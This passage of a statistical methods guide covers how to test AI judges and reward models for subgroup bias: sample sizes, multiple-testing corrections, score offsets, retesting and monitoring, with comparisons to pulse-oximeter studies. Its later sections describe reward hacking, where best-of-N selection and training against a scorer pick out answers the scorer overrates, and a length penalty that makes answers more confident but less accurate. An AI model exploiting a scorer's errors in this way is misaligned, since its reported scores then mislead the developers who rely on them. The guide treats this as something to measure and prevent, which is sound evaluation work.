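Suppose a developer can pay for 600 ratings in a subgroup. The judge's error varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.9 and between answers to one prompt with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a single rater's random error has a standard deviation of 1. The developer could divide the ratings in several ways:

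| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Raters per answer | Standard error of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 0.20 |

The money is best spent on new prompts, then on more answers to the same prompts, and last on more raters. This order holds for any values of the three standard deviations, because each new prompt comes with a new answer and a new rating, so adding prompts averages out all three kinds of error. The order could change if prompts are expensive to write, or if raters can score a second answer to a familiar prompt much faster than an answer to a new one.

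Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated comparisons between two AI models using five datasets of human labels. For each dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, but almost always with more than ten raters per item. The extra raters mainly helped measures that use the whole spread of opinion, whereas bias depends only on averages.

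Ratings by the same person are clustered too. Pandita and colleagues' later work on annotators used 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who had given each rating, and 0.045 when it accounted for this. The panel should therefore include many people, even if each answer gets only one rating.

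A few raters per answer may be worthwhile for other purposes. Omar and colleagues simulated their test of whether a human rater can be replaced, and found that panels of three used ratings most efficiently. Tasks with only two labels, or with few ratings per item, needed more items.

If the developer wants to know how good a subgroup's answers are, and not how biased the judge is, the judge's scores can reduce the number of human ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many ratings are needed when a judge scores everything and people score a random sample. If people alone would have to rate n* answers, and R² is the squared correlation between judge and human scores, the number of human ratings can't fall below:

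n* × (1 − R²)

For n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, the minimum is 60 human ratings, and a study with 2,000 judge scores would need 65. A weak judge hardly helps. If R² is 0.1 and n* is 100, doubling the judge's scores from 200 to 400 reduces the number of human ratings needed only from 95 to 92.

R² can differ between subgroups, so each subgroup needs its own estimate. A developer who used the overall R² would collect too few ratings in the subgroups where the judge is worst. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also sets a minimum of 15 human labels, below which its software reports no statistics.

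### Testing many subgroups

If a judge has to pass in every subgroup, each subgroup's test needs more power. A good judge with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 41% chance of passing all four. Raising each chance to 95% guarantees at least an 80% chance of passing all four.

When the analyst is searching for biased subgroups, the problem is false alarms. If a judge has no differential bias, and the analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. There are several ways to correct for this:

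- **Bonferroni** divides 5% by the number of tests and uses the result as the cut-off for every p-value.
- **Holm** starts with the smallest p-value and uses the Bonferroni cut-off. It then divides 5% by one test fewer each time, stopping at the first p-value that misses its cut-off.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** multiplies the Bonferroni cut-off by each p-value's rank. It finds the largest p-value that meets its cut-off and flags that one and all smaller ones.

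Here are the results for five subgroups:

| Subgroup | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Flagged | | A | A and B | A, B, C and D |

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Holm flags at least as many subgroups as Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except for planning the sample size. Benjamini–Hochberg allows more false alarms but limits their expected share of the flagged subgroups to 5%. That suits a first search, after which the developer will test each flagged subgroup again on new data.

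The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction to every comparison between models, including those the user might not have reported. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* divides its tests into four families, chosen in advance, and corrects for multiple comparisons within each family.

These corrections raise the sample size needed. With 20 tests and a Bonferroni cut-off, detecting a gap of 0.5 takes 221 answers in each subgroup, compared with 116 for a single test.

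Testing combinations of properties takes far more answers. Five languages, four kinds of task and three answer lengths make 60 combinations, which would need almost 7,000 answers at 116 each. Showing that a language gap differs between tasks is also harder, because the analyst has to subtract one gap from another. If the standard deviations are equal, showing that the gap is 0.5 points larger in mathematics than in writing takes four times as many answers as detecting a 0.5-point gap between the languages. A developer should therefore test only the combinations that matter most, or those where earlier evidence suggests a problem.

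### Sampling rare groups

A random sample of 2,000 answers contains only about 40 from a subgroup that makes up 2% of traffic. The developer should instead decide how many answers each subgroup needs and sample each subgroup separately.

When a subgroup is oversampled, the plain average bias in the sample no longer describes ordinary use. Suppose second-language answers are 20% of traffic but half the sample, and the bias is +0.80 for them and +0.10 for standard answers. The sample average is +0.45. Weighting each subgroup's bias by its share of traffic gives the correct figure, 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.10 = +0.24. The subgroup biases need no weighting if the developer sampled at random within each subgroup.

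Kim's method can also assign more human ratings to groups where the judge predicts human scores poorly. This took up to 12.9% fewer ratings than sampling every group at the same rate when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but only about 2% fewer when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. Equal numbers are a reasonable default unless the pilot shows large differences in R² between groups.

### Simulating the study first

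The formulas for limits of agreement assume roughly normal differences. If pilot data show that the differences are skewed, the developer can simulate the study instead.

Toften, Kjellstadli and colleagues (2024), in *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward*, planned a study this way. They were testing a radar device that measures breathing without touching the patient. They wanted the limits of agreement, including their confidence intervals, to fall within 1.2 breaths a minute of zero. The differences in their earlier data weren't normal, so for each possible number of patients they simulated 10,000 studies:

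1. Draw that number of patients from the earlier data, with replacement.
2. Draw measurements from each of those patients, also with replacement.
3. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the limits of agreement.
4. Count how many simulated studies have limits inside the target.

The smallest sample size with more than 80% success was 36 patients. The researchers recruited 41 but excluded nine whom they had monitored for less than 30 minutes, leaving 32. For one version of the device, the upper limit was 1.19, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.38, so the study missed its target. The device still easily met the clinical limit of 3 breaths a minute.

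A sample of 36 was probably too small, and this may be a bigger reason for the miss than losing four patients. As the paper describes it, the simulation counted a study as successful if its estimated limits were inside the target, without checking their confidence intervals, which is an easier test than the real study had to pass.

The paper also treats 1,112 readings from the 32 patients as independent, because the correlation within patients was below 0.05. But with about 35 readings per patient, a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 2.7, so the readings could be equivalent to only about 410 independent ones.

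For an AI judge, the simulation should draw prompts first and then answers to each prompt. The analyst can add a constant to one subgroup's differences to create the true gap assumed in the plan, then calculate the interval exactly as in the main study. The power is the share of simulated studies in which the judge passes.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* fits a statistical model to existing ratings and generates new ones from it. You can then try more raters per item than the original data contain, though the results depend on how well the model fits.

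A simulation can't include errors that are missing from the pilot. If a judge makes a disastrous mistake on 1% of prompts, a pilot with 50 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of those prompts.

Simulating power after the study is also of little use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared AI-written labels with human-written ones, then used a simulation to check whether the sample had been large enough. The power was above 0.99 with about 20 concepts, but the simulation assumed that the true difference equaled the measured one. Power calculated this way is high whenever a result is clearly significant, so it adds little to the confidence interval.

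### How large published studies are

Medical researchers often skip these calculations too. *A descriptive study of samples sizes used in agreement studies* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 82 medical studies and found that only 27 justified their sample size. The median sample size was 50 for continuous measurements and 119 for categorical ones. Studies that used limits of agreement had a median of 65. With the running example's standard deviations, dividing 65 answers equally between two subgroups would give 80% power to detect only gaps of about 0.9 points or more. Kim says researchers who validate AI judges don't typically justify their sample sizes either.

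A study can be large enough for its main question and still too small to compare subgroups. Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, tested three oximeters on 100 patients in Brazil. They chose this sample size to compare the devices' average errors. Ten of the patients had dark skin, six had light skin and none had very light skin.

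The researchers estimated how much each device's bias changed over a 100° range of skin tone, measured on the back of the hand:

| Device | Change in bias, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| G-Tech | −2.05 | −4.99 to 0.87 |
| Multilaser | −2.04 | −4.78 to 0.83 |
| Nihon Kohden | +0.35 | −1.86 to 2.81 |

Barros and colleagues report "no evidence of skin‐tone bias" and add that they can't entirely exclude a small effect. But the study can't rule out a large effect either, because the first two intervals include effects of more than 4 points, far above the FDA's draft limit of 1.5. The best estimates for those two devices are larger than any gap in EXAKT, and the paper's regression results suggest that they too read higher on darker skin.

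A study with the same mix of patients would need about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the G-Tech device met the 1.5-point limit, assuming the device had no skin-tone effect. Recruiting more people with very light and very dark skin would reduce this number, because a wider spread of skin tones makes the slope easier to estimate. If the standard deviation of skin tone were twice as large, a quarter as many patients would be enough. The same applies to answer length or any other continuous property of an AI judge's inputs.

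### A plan for five subgroups

Suppose an AI judge marks answers in English from writers with five first languages. The developer wants to show that its bias for each of the four second-language groups is within 0.5 points of its bias for native English speakers. The plan assumes:

- a true gap of 0.1 points for each group
- a 95% chance of passing each comparison, and so at least 80% for all four
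- one answer per prompt
- four minutes per rating
- the same raters for all five groups, so that differences in severity cancel out

The native-speaker group is used in all four comparisons, so making it about 1.6 times as large as the others is efficient. With five raters per answer, the standard deviations are 1.2 and 1.5, as before. With one rater, whose random error has a standard deviation of 1, they rise to about 1.5 and 1.75.

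| First language | Share of traffic | Answers, five raters each | Hours | Answers, one rater each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 415 | 138 | 580 | 39 |
| Spanish | 9% | 260 | 87 | 365 | 24 |
| Arabic | 5% | 260 | 87 | 365 | 24 |
| Hindi | 4% | 260 | 87 | 365 | 24 |
| Korean | 2% | 260 | 87 | 365 | 24 |
| Total | 100% | 1,455 | 485 | 2,040 | 136 |

Using one rater per answer takes less than a third of the time. Having a second person rate a fifth of the answers, to measure how much raters disagree, would add about 27 hours.

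The total is sensitive to the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them in the single-rater plan:

| Change | Hours |
|---|---|
| None | 136 |
| True gaps of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 240 |
| Five answers per prompt, with a correlation of 0.3 and different prompts for each group | 299 |
| A margin of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 540 |

A developer with only 40 hours could compare one second-language group with native speakers, which takes about 36 hours for an 80% chance of passing. Spreading the 40 hours over all five groups would give each comparison only about a one-in-three chance of passing.

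## Correcting, restricting or retesting a scorer that fails

The judge in the running example, with a measured gap of 0.70 points, hasn't passed at a margin of 0.5. Its developer has several options:

| Response | When it is sound |
|---|---|
| Collect more data | The interval crosses the margin and the judge has a fair chance of passing |
| Correct the scores | The bias is similar for good and bad answers, and the developer knows each answer's subgroup |
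| Retrain the scorer or rewrite its prompt | The developer has an idea of the cause, and fresh data for testing the new version |
| Restrict its use | The error is harmless for some uses |
| Send the subgroup to human raters | The errors are too scattered to correct, or could do serious harm |
| Disclose the error | The people who rely on the scores can allow for it |

More data would probably confirm the failure here. If every gap was equally plausible before the study, the chance that the true gap is below 0.5 is about one in five. A developer who collects more data should set the new sample size in advance, because retesting after every batch would give a biased judge many chances to pass by luck.

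Human rating takes a lot of time. If the judge scores 1,000 answers a day, a fifth of them by second-language writers, and each human rating takes four minutes, rating that subgroup would take about 13 hours a day. Disclosing the problem takes little work, but it only helps people who can act on it, such as a researcher comparing two models, and not a student who sees only a final grade.

### Subtracting an offset

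The simplest correction is to subtract each subgroup's measured bias from its scores. The bias is 0.10 points for standard answers and 0.80 points for second-language answers. If the judge gives a new batch of second-language answers an average of 6.9, the corrected average is 6.1.

The offset of 0.80 is itself an estimate from 50 answers, and any error in it shifts every corrected score the same way. For N new answers, the standard error of the corrected average is:

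√(1.5²/N + 1.5²/50)

Scoring more answers shrinks only the first term:

| New answers | 95% margin of error on the corrected average |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.0 |
| 50 | ±0.60 |
| 1,000 | ±0.44 |
| Unlimited | ±0.43 |

The correction is therefore useful for averages but of little use for a single answer, because a corrected score of 6.1 could correspond to a panel score anywhere from about 3 to 9.

The corrected differential bias is always exactly zero on the answers used to estimate the offsets, so this result is not evidence that the correction worked. On new answers, the gap could be up to about 0.45 points in either direction, which is just inside the margin. If the 50 answers came from only ten prompts, the gap could be up to 0.76 points, and the corrected judge would not pass.

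When a developer corrects only the worst of many subgroups, the measured offsets will tend to be too large, so the partially pooled estimate is a better choice. In the earlier example of a language with a measured bias of +1.2 from 20 answers, the developer would subtract 0.64 rather than 1.2.

A constant offset also fails if the bias changes with answer quality. The Swahili judge with a slope of 0.6 scored weak answers 1.7 points too high and strong ones 0.7 points too low. Subtracting its average bias of 0.5 would still leave weak answers 1.2 points too high, and strong ones would then be 1.2 points too low.

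Whole-number scores cause another problem. With a pass mark of 6, subtracting either 0.10 or 0.80 turns a 6 into a fail and leaves a 7 as a pass, so the two offsets affect both subgroups' verdicts in the same way. Subtracting only the gap of 0.70 from second-language scores would avoid this, as would averaging several runs of the judge to get fractional scores. If the judge gives only verdicts, the correction based on sensitivity and specificity applies instead.

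### Should group membership change a score?

Subtracting 0.80 points from every second-language answer is right on average, but if the differences are normally distributed, it moves 39% of those scores further from the panel's. Adjusting scores according to who wrote the answer can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting employment-test scores by race, sex or national origin.

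Often the developer doesn't know which group an answer belongs to and would have to guess from the text. Suppose a detector flags 80% of second-language answers and wrongly flags 10% of standard-English ones, and the developer subtracts 0.70 from every flagged answer's score. The average gap falls from 0.70 to 0.21. But only a fifth of all answers are second-language, so a third of the answers marked down are in standard English.

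Leaving the scores alone also treats the groups unequally, since the judge already favours one of them. The objection to correcting scores by group is weaker for properties of the text, such as its length or language, which anyone can check. For properties of the writer, it is usually better to use group labels when testing and retraining the scorer but not when scoring. Restricting the judge to certain groups, or sending one group to human raters, also requires labels during scoring.

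### Changing the reward model or the training rewards

Retraining on counterfactual pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, needs no labels at scoring time. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) avoided both scoring-time labels and retraining. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlated most strongly with each of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. They then fixed those neurons at their median activity whenever the model scored an answer. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in a model with 2 billion parameters and 0.085% in one with 7 billion.

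The effect on accuracy was small. On pairs where the shorter answer was better, accuracy rose by only about 0.1 points in both models. On pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger. A plain length penalty raised the larger model's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the correct answer was shorter, but lowered it by 1.7 points where the longer answer was better.

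Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to choose training data for language models. These are the results for Llama-3-8B with the smaller reward model:

| Reward model | Longer answer chosen | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| With neurons fixed | 52% | 50.1% | 41.9% |
| With length penalty | 26% | 40.2% | 44.5% |

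The length penalty looks excessive, and the intervention improved both win rates. But an AI judge decided the wins and no human panel rated the answers, so we don't know how often people would have chosen the longer answer.

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, changed the rewards during training instead. Their language model proposes improvements to software, and a reward model trained on past results scores the proposals. Some families of methods earned higher rewards on average, and training made the model propose those families more and more often. The researchers therefore subtracted this amount from each proposal's reward:

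β × s × (family's mean reward − average of the family means) / σ

Here s is the standard deviation of rewards among the proposals for one task, σ is the standard deviation of the family means, and β sets the strength of the correction. The correction multiplies the gaps between families by 1 − βs/σ and leaves the gaps within a family unchanged. If βs/σ is 0.4, a one-point gap between families shrinks to 0.6 points. Zou and colleagues exempted the best proposal in each family so that good ideas from a favoured family could still win.

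On a benchmark built from records of a contest to train a small language model quickly, the share of proposals from the most common family fell from 62% to 34%. The share of cases where the top proposal belonged to the recorded family rose from 22% to 43%, though these seem to be just 5 and 10 cases out of 23.

This offset is a family's average reward, not its bias relative to a reference, and a family may average higher because its ideas are better. The most common family's share rose from 49% to 63% with more accurate reward models, which suggests that part of the gap between families was real. Removing a real gap may be acceptable if the aim is variety. But a developer who subtracted each language's average score would remove true differences in quality along with the bias.

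### Why optimised answers are over-scored

Unlike a patient's finger in an oximeter, a language model trained on a scorer's ratings adapts to get better ones. It produces more of whatever scores highly, including answers that the scorer overrates. The scorer's bias can therefore be much larger on the answers that users eventually receive than on ordinary answers.

Best-of-N sampling shows this without any training. The highest score among N answers usually belongs to an answer that is both good and overrated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the same effect when an AI system chooses among proposed changes to itself. In its simplest form:

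average overstatement = (1 − h) × s × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, h is the share of their variance that reflects true quality, and κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose the developer has removed the judge's bias in both subgroups of the running example. True quality among the answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's errors have standard deviations of 1.2 for standard answers and 1.5 for second-language ones. The bias on the selected answers is then:

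| Answers per prompt | κ | Bias, standard | Bias, second-language | Differential bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | +1.07 | +1.45 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 1.87 | +1.72 | +2.33 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +2.31 | +3.13 | 0.82 |

A judge with no differential bias on ordinary answers exceeds the 0.5 margin once it picks the best of 20, because its errors vary more in one subgroup. The table overstates this effect if some of the error is the same for every answer to a prompt, since a shared error doesn't change which answer wins.

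In this example, the selected answers still improve as N rises, though less than their scores do. Rare, large scoring errors can make the selected answers worse as N rises. If one answer in 100 has a flaw that earns it the top score, the chance of selecting a flawed answer is 1% with one candidate, 18% with 20 and 63% with 100. A test on 50 ordinary answers would probably include no flawed ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) both show true quality rising and then falling as N increases.

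With a pass/fail judge, extra candidates eventually stop helping. As their number grows, the chance that the selected answer is good approaches the share of passed answers that are good, according to a formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). The earlier judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and specificities of 0.7 in English and 0.5 in Swahili. If only 10% of candidates are good, the selected answer has at most a 25% chance of being good in English and 17% in Swahili, however many candidates the model writes.

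Holding back test data doesn't solve this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on separate test data but still greatly overstates the result of the option it recommends. That option falls in a region where the model is wrong, and few of the test data come from that region.

A developer can reduce the problem by drawing an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. In a study of robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), this helped modestly with 75 candidates, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, which worked better than ordinary best-of-N as N grew. Answers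 in a rare dialect may also look unusual, so a developer should check whether the penalty creates a new differential bias.

### When fixing one bias makes another worse

Training against a corrected scorer can create new problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores, subtracting a penalty for length. They ran each of three penalty strengths four times:

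| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more confident. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and the shorter answers may also have been worse for other reasons.

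They also retested a published method that estimates the effect of length on rewards and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when the prompts were pooled. But within prompts, four of the models ended with a negative correlation, and in three of those it was further from zero than the original correlation. The pooled figure was misleading because best-of-N compares answers within a prompt.

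The paper proves that no measure calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. The proof constructs four starting models for which the same correction gives identical test results but different outcomes after training. None of the 30 published mitigation studies that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough information to rule out a shifted bias or lower quality.

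A retest should therefore use optimised outputs:

1. Apply best-of-N with the N used in practice, or train a model briefly against the scorer.
2. Sample the resulting outputs from every subgroup, and have the human panel rate them without seeing the scores.
3. Subtract the bias on ordinary outputs from the bias on these. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests this comparison for separating what optimisation added from what was already there.
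4. Measure side effects as well. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, with two or more starting models.

The developer should do this after any correction and before deployment, and repeat it when N increases or a different model is trained against the scorer. In a long training run, testing at intervals makes sense because the model may start exploiting new errors as it changes.

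### Which changes need new evidence

Medical regulators have rules for deciding when an old test no longer covers a changed device. Under the FDA's draft oximeter guidance, a manufacturer is likely to need a new submission if it significantly changes the sensor, the algorithm or its inputs, or if it extends the device to new patients, such as children under 12.

Manufacturers of AI devices can get some changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The FDA's December 2024 version includes these hypothetical examples:

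| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original's | Claiming to predict an emergency before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software | Adding smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

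The monitor has to stay within a margin of the original device, not just of the previous version, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each update could increase an AI judge's differential bias by 0.2 points, five updates could add a full point.

For AI judges, different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What to retest | New human scores? |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version or reworded prompt | Every subgroup | Not if the existing test answers still resemble current ones |
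| New rubric | Every subgroup | Yes, because the old scores measure something else |
| New language, task or group of users | The new subgroup | Yes |
| Different system being scored, or a larger N | That system's outputs in every subgroup | Yes |

Testing a new judge version can take much less work than testing a new oximeter, because the developer can rescore answers that people have already rated. But a developer who tries many prompts on the same answers and keeps the best will get too favourable a result, so the final test still needs answers that weren't used for tuning.

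A plan for a judge could let the developer reword the prompt but not the rubric, as long as every differential bias stays within 0.5 points and no subgroup's specificity falls more than 5 points below the original. The plan should also specify when to return to the previous version.

### Monitoring with a fixed set of answers

A judge can change without its developer doing anything, for example if a provider updates a hosted model. The developer can detect this without new human ratings by rescoring a fixed set of answers and comparing the new scores with the judge's earlier ones.

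Suppose the set has 40 answers in each of five subgroups, and an answer's score changes between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average change in a subgroup then has a standard error of 0.08, so a shift of 0.16 points would be significant at the 5% level. But checking five subgroups every week means 260 tests a year, which would produce about 13 false alarms. Requiring a shift of three standard errors, or 0.24 points, would reduce this to fewer than one a year.

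A fixed set can't show that users have started asking different questions or that a new model makes different mistakes, so the developer also needs human ratings of a fresh sample from time to time. The developer should also track each subgroup's share of traffic and its rate of missing scores. Nobody should use the fixed answers for training or tuning.

### What to publish

The sample label in the FDA's oximeter draft warns that "differences in skin tones may affect the accuracy of oxygen level readings". It gives neither the direction nor the size of the error, so a user can't allow for it. A more useful statement about the judge in the running example would be:

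> Compared with a human panel, this judge scores second-language answers 0.70 points higher than standard ones on a 10-point scale (95% interval 0.25 to 1.15). This exceeds our limit of 0.5, so the judge is not suitable for comparing the two groups. We tested 50 second-language answers and have not tested answers selected by best-of-N.

Besides the items in the adapted Bland–Altman checklist, a published report should state:

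- the rubric and the date of the test
- who the human raters were, and whether they saw the judge's scores
- any correction to the scores, the data used to estimate it and the uncertainty it adds
- whether the test covered ordinary outputs, optimised outputs or both
- the uses that the results support, and the subgroups that nobody tested
- the changes since the last full test, and the plan for monitoring and for returning to an earlier version

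The report should include earlier versions of the scorer that failed. If a developer tested ten prompts and published only the one that passed, readers would not know that it may have passed by chance.
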